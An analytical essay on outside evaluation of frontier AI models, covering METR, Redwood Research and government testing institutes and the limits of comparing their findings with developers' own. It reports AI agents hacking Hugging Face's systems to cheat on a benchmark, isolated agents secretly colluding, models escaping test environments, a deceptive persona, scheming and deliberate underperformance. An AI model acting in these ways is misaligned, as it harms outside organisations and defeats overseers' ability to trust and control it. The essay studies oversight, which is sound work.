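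It is less clear what Anthropic wanted METR to find. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month while its chief executive was calling for slower development. A report of rapid progress might attract investors and alarm regulators. The job talks that Bak-Coleman criticised could also have biased one evaluator, but we cannot tell in which direction.

METR listed reasons its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Further automation, however, could make the estimate too low. METR found no major obstacle to another year of progress, but its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, so an evaluator who left after two weeks might have reached a different conclusion.

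### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face was the first outsider to notice. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to look for flaws and no access to the agents, but the break-in gave it a strong reason to investigate.

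METR and Redwood Research then examined how the agents had behaved. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test would score them, and less at stealing the answers.

OpenAI also investigated how likely the behaviour was in its products. It found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the set-up used for ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If an agent attacked something in one run in ten before the change, it would do so in fewer than one in 1,000 afterwards. At that rate, a customer who makes a few requests would be unlikely to see an attack, but a company that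 ran the agents 100,000 times could still see up to 100.

These findings are compatible, and they differ mostly because the outside evaluators and OpenAI were addressing different questions. The evaluators were explaining what had happened inside OpenAI, while OpenAI's comparison helps predict what might happen outside the company. Access also mattered, because METR and Redwood received the fuller transcripts late.

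Anthropic itself disclosed a second set of incidents, in which its models had got out of test environments and into the real systems of other organisations. Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was investigating, so an outside evaluator may still learn why it happened.

### Government testers and reviews of method

Government institutes that test unreleased models do not depend on developers for income, but this independence may not explain why an institute's results differ from those in the developer's system card. The difference can have a simpler cause, such as the token budget, which greatly affected results in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluation. If a developer tests with a small budget and an institute with a large one, the institute may report that the model is more dangerous, even if both have the same beliefs and interests.

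The version of the model, the tools it can use and the filters around it can have similar effects. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, tried to address this in a joint exercise. Its members tested one model using two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and documented their approaches so that they could discuss how differences in method had affected the results. Anyone comparing an institute's results with a developer's needs a similar record before attributing the remaining difference to independence.

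How long evaluators have with a model also matters. If the UK institute had found nothing new in its few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, that would have been weak evidence that there was nothing more to find.

Outside testers often measure something the developer has not tried to measure. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that METR estimated the length of task the model could complete, while SecureBio tested its knowledge of virology. Several organisations could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI says this let them identify deliberate underperformance and scheming that might not be visible in the answers. New results from such work depend in large part on the question asked and the access given, both of which the developer helped to arrange.

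Outside reviewers can also improve a developer's own tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI retrained it to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside reviewers spent several weeks reviewing the method and changed the final procedure. They did not repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the largest AI companies have the equipment.

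OpenAI recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it adopted and gave its reasons for rejecting the others. Readers can follow individual suggestions, which makes this a better record of an outsider's contribution than most, but it leaves out any criticism the assessors decided not to make. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the results.

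### When insiders were ahead

These cases give little evidence that outside evaluators regularly find dangers developers didn't know about. METR agreed with the central conclusion of both risk reports. OpenAI saw most of Anthropic's findings as confirmation, and McCandlish said much the same of METR's work on acceleration.

Unless an outside evaluator is present during training, the developer will also be the first to find any flaw that it repairs before release. For example, Anthropic observed a "deceptive AI persona" in early, internal versions of a model. METR learned of it from the company's materials and asked for more detail.

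Outside evaluators make mistakes too, as METR did with its first estimate for GPT-5.4, which it cut by about half after reading the logs.

Confirmation still has some value to people who distrust the developer. A regulator who suspected Anthropic of playing down the risk from Opus 4.6 could have learned something from METR's agreement, particularly because METR had criticised the evidence. Someone who already trusted Anthropic's conclusion would have learned mostly that the survey was poor.

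### Why these comparisons cannot identify a cause

Developers and evaluators arranged all of these evaluations by agreement, whereas Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors in Gujarat at random. Anthropic may invite METR because it expects useful criticism, while a company with more to hide may invite nobody. If so, the companies we can observe are the ones least likely to have a large gap between their own findings and an outsider's.

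Most of the detailed comparisons come from METR, which takes no payment from developers, has unusual technical skill and concentrates on catastrophic risks. Because these characteristics always occur together, we cannot tell whether METR would have made a given finding without one of them. In early 2026, METR examined internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. This could help to compare the companies, but a test of independence would need different evaluators to examine the same company.

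The mutual tests of 2025 come closer to that, because two skilled teams examined the same six models. But the teams differed in employer, experience, tools and the questions they asked, and each knew its own company's models far better than the other's. If Anthropic had found a fault in GPT-4.1 that OpenAI had missed, any of those differences could explain it.

Prior beliefs are even harder to recover. The closest things to recorded priors in these cases are Kwa's post and Greenblatt's forecast, and each is one person's opinion about a related quantity. METR wrote in its final report that acceleration would be surprising, but gave no probability from before the investigation. People who have seen a result tend to misremember what they expected, so asking them afterwards would not replace a record made beforehand.

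Unpublished evaluations could make new findings look rarer or more common than they are. Suppose outsiders find something new in 40 of 100 evaluations. If half of those 40 become public, along with 90 per cent of the other 60, readers will see 74 evaluations, of which 27 per cent contain something new. If instead 90 per cent of the 40 and only 30 per cent of the 60 become public, the share will appear to be 67 per cent. Contracts that let a developer block a report tend to lower the apparent share, and journalists' interest in bad news tends to raise it.

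Random assignment would solve the selection problem, but there are few frontier models. Suppose paid evaluators find a new serious flaw in 40 per cent of models and unpaid ones in 60 per cent. An experiment with one evaluator per model would need about 97 models in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Researchers could get an answer sooner by giving several evaluators the same model, randomly choosing who pays each one, and collecting their sealed predictions before they start.
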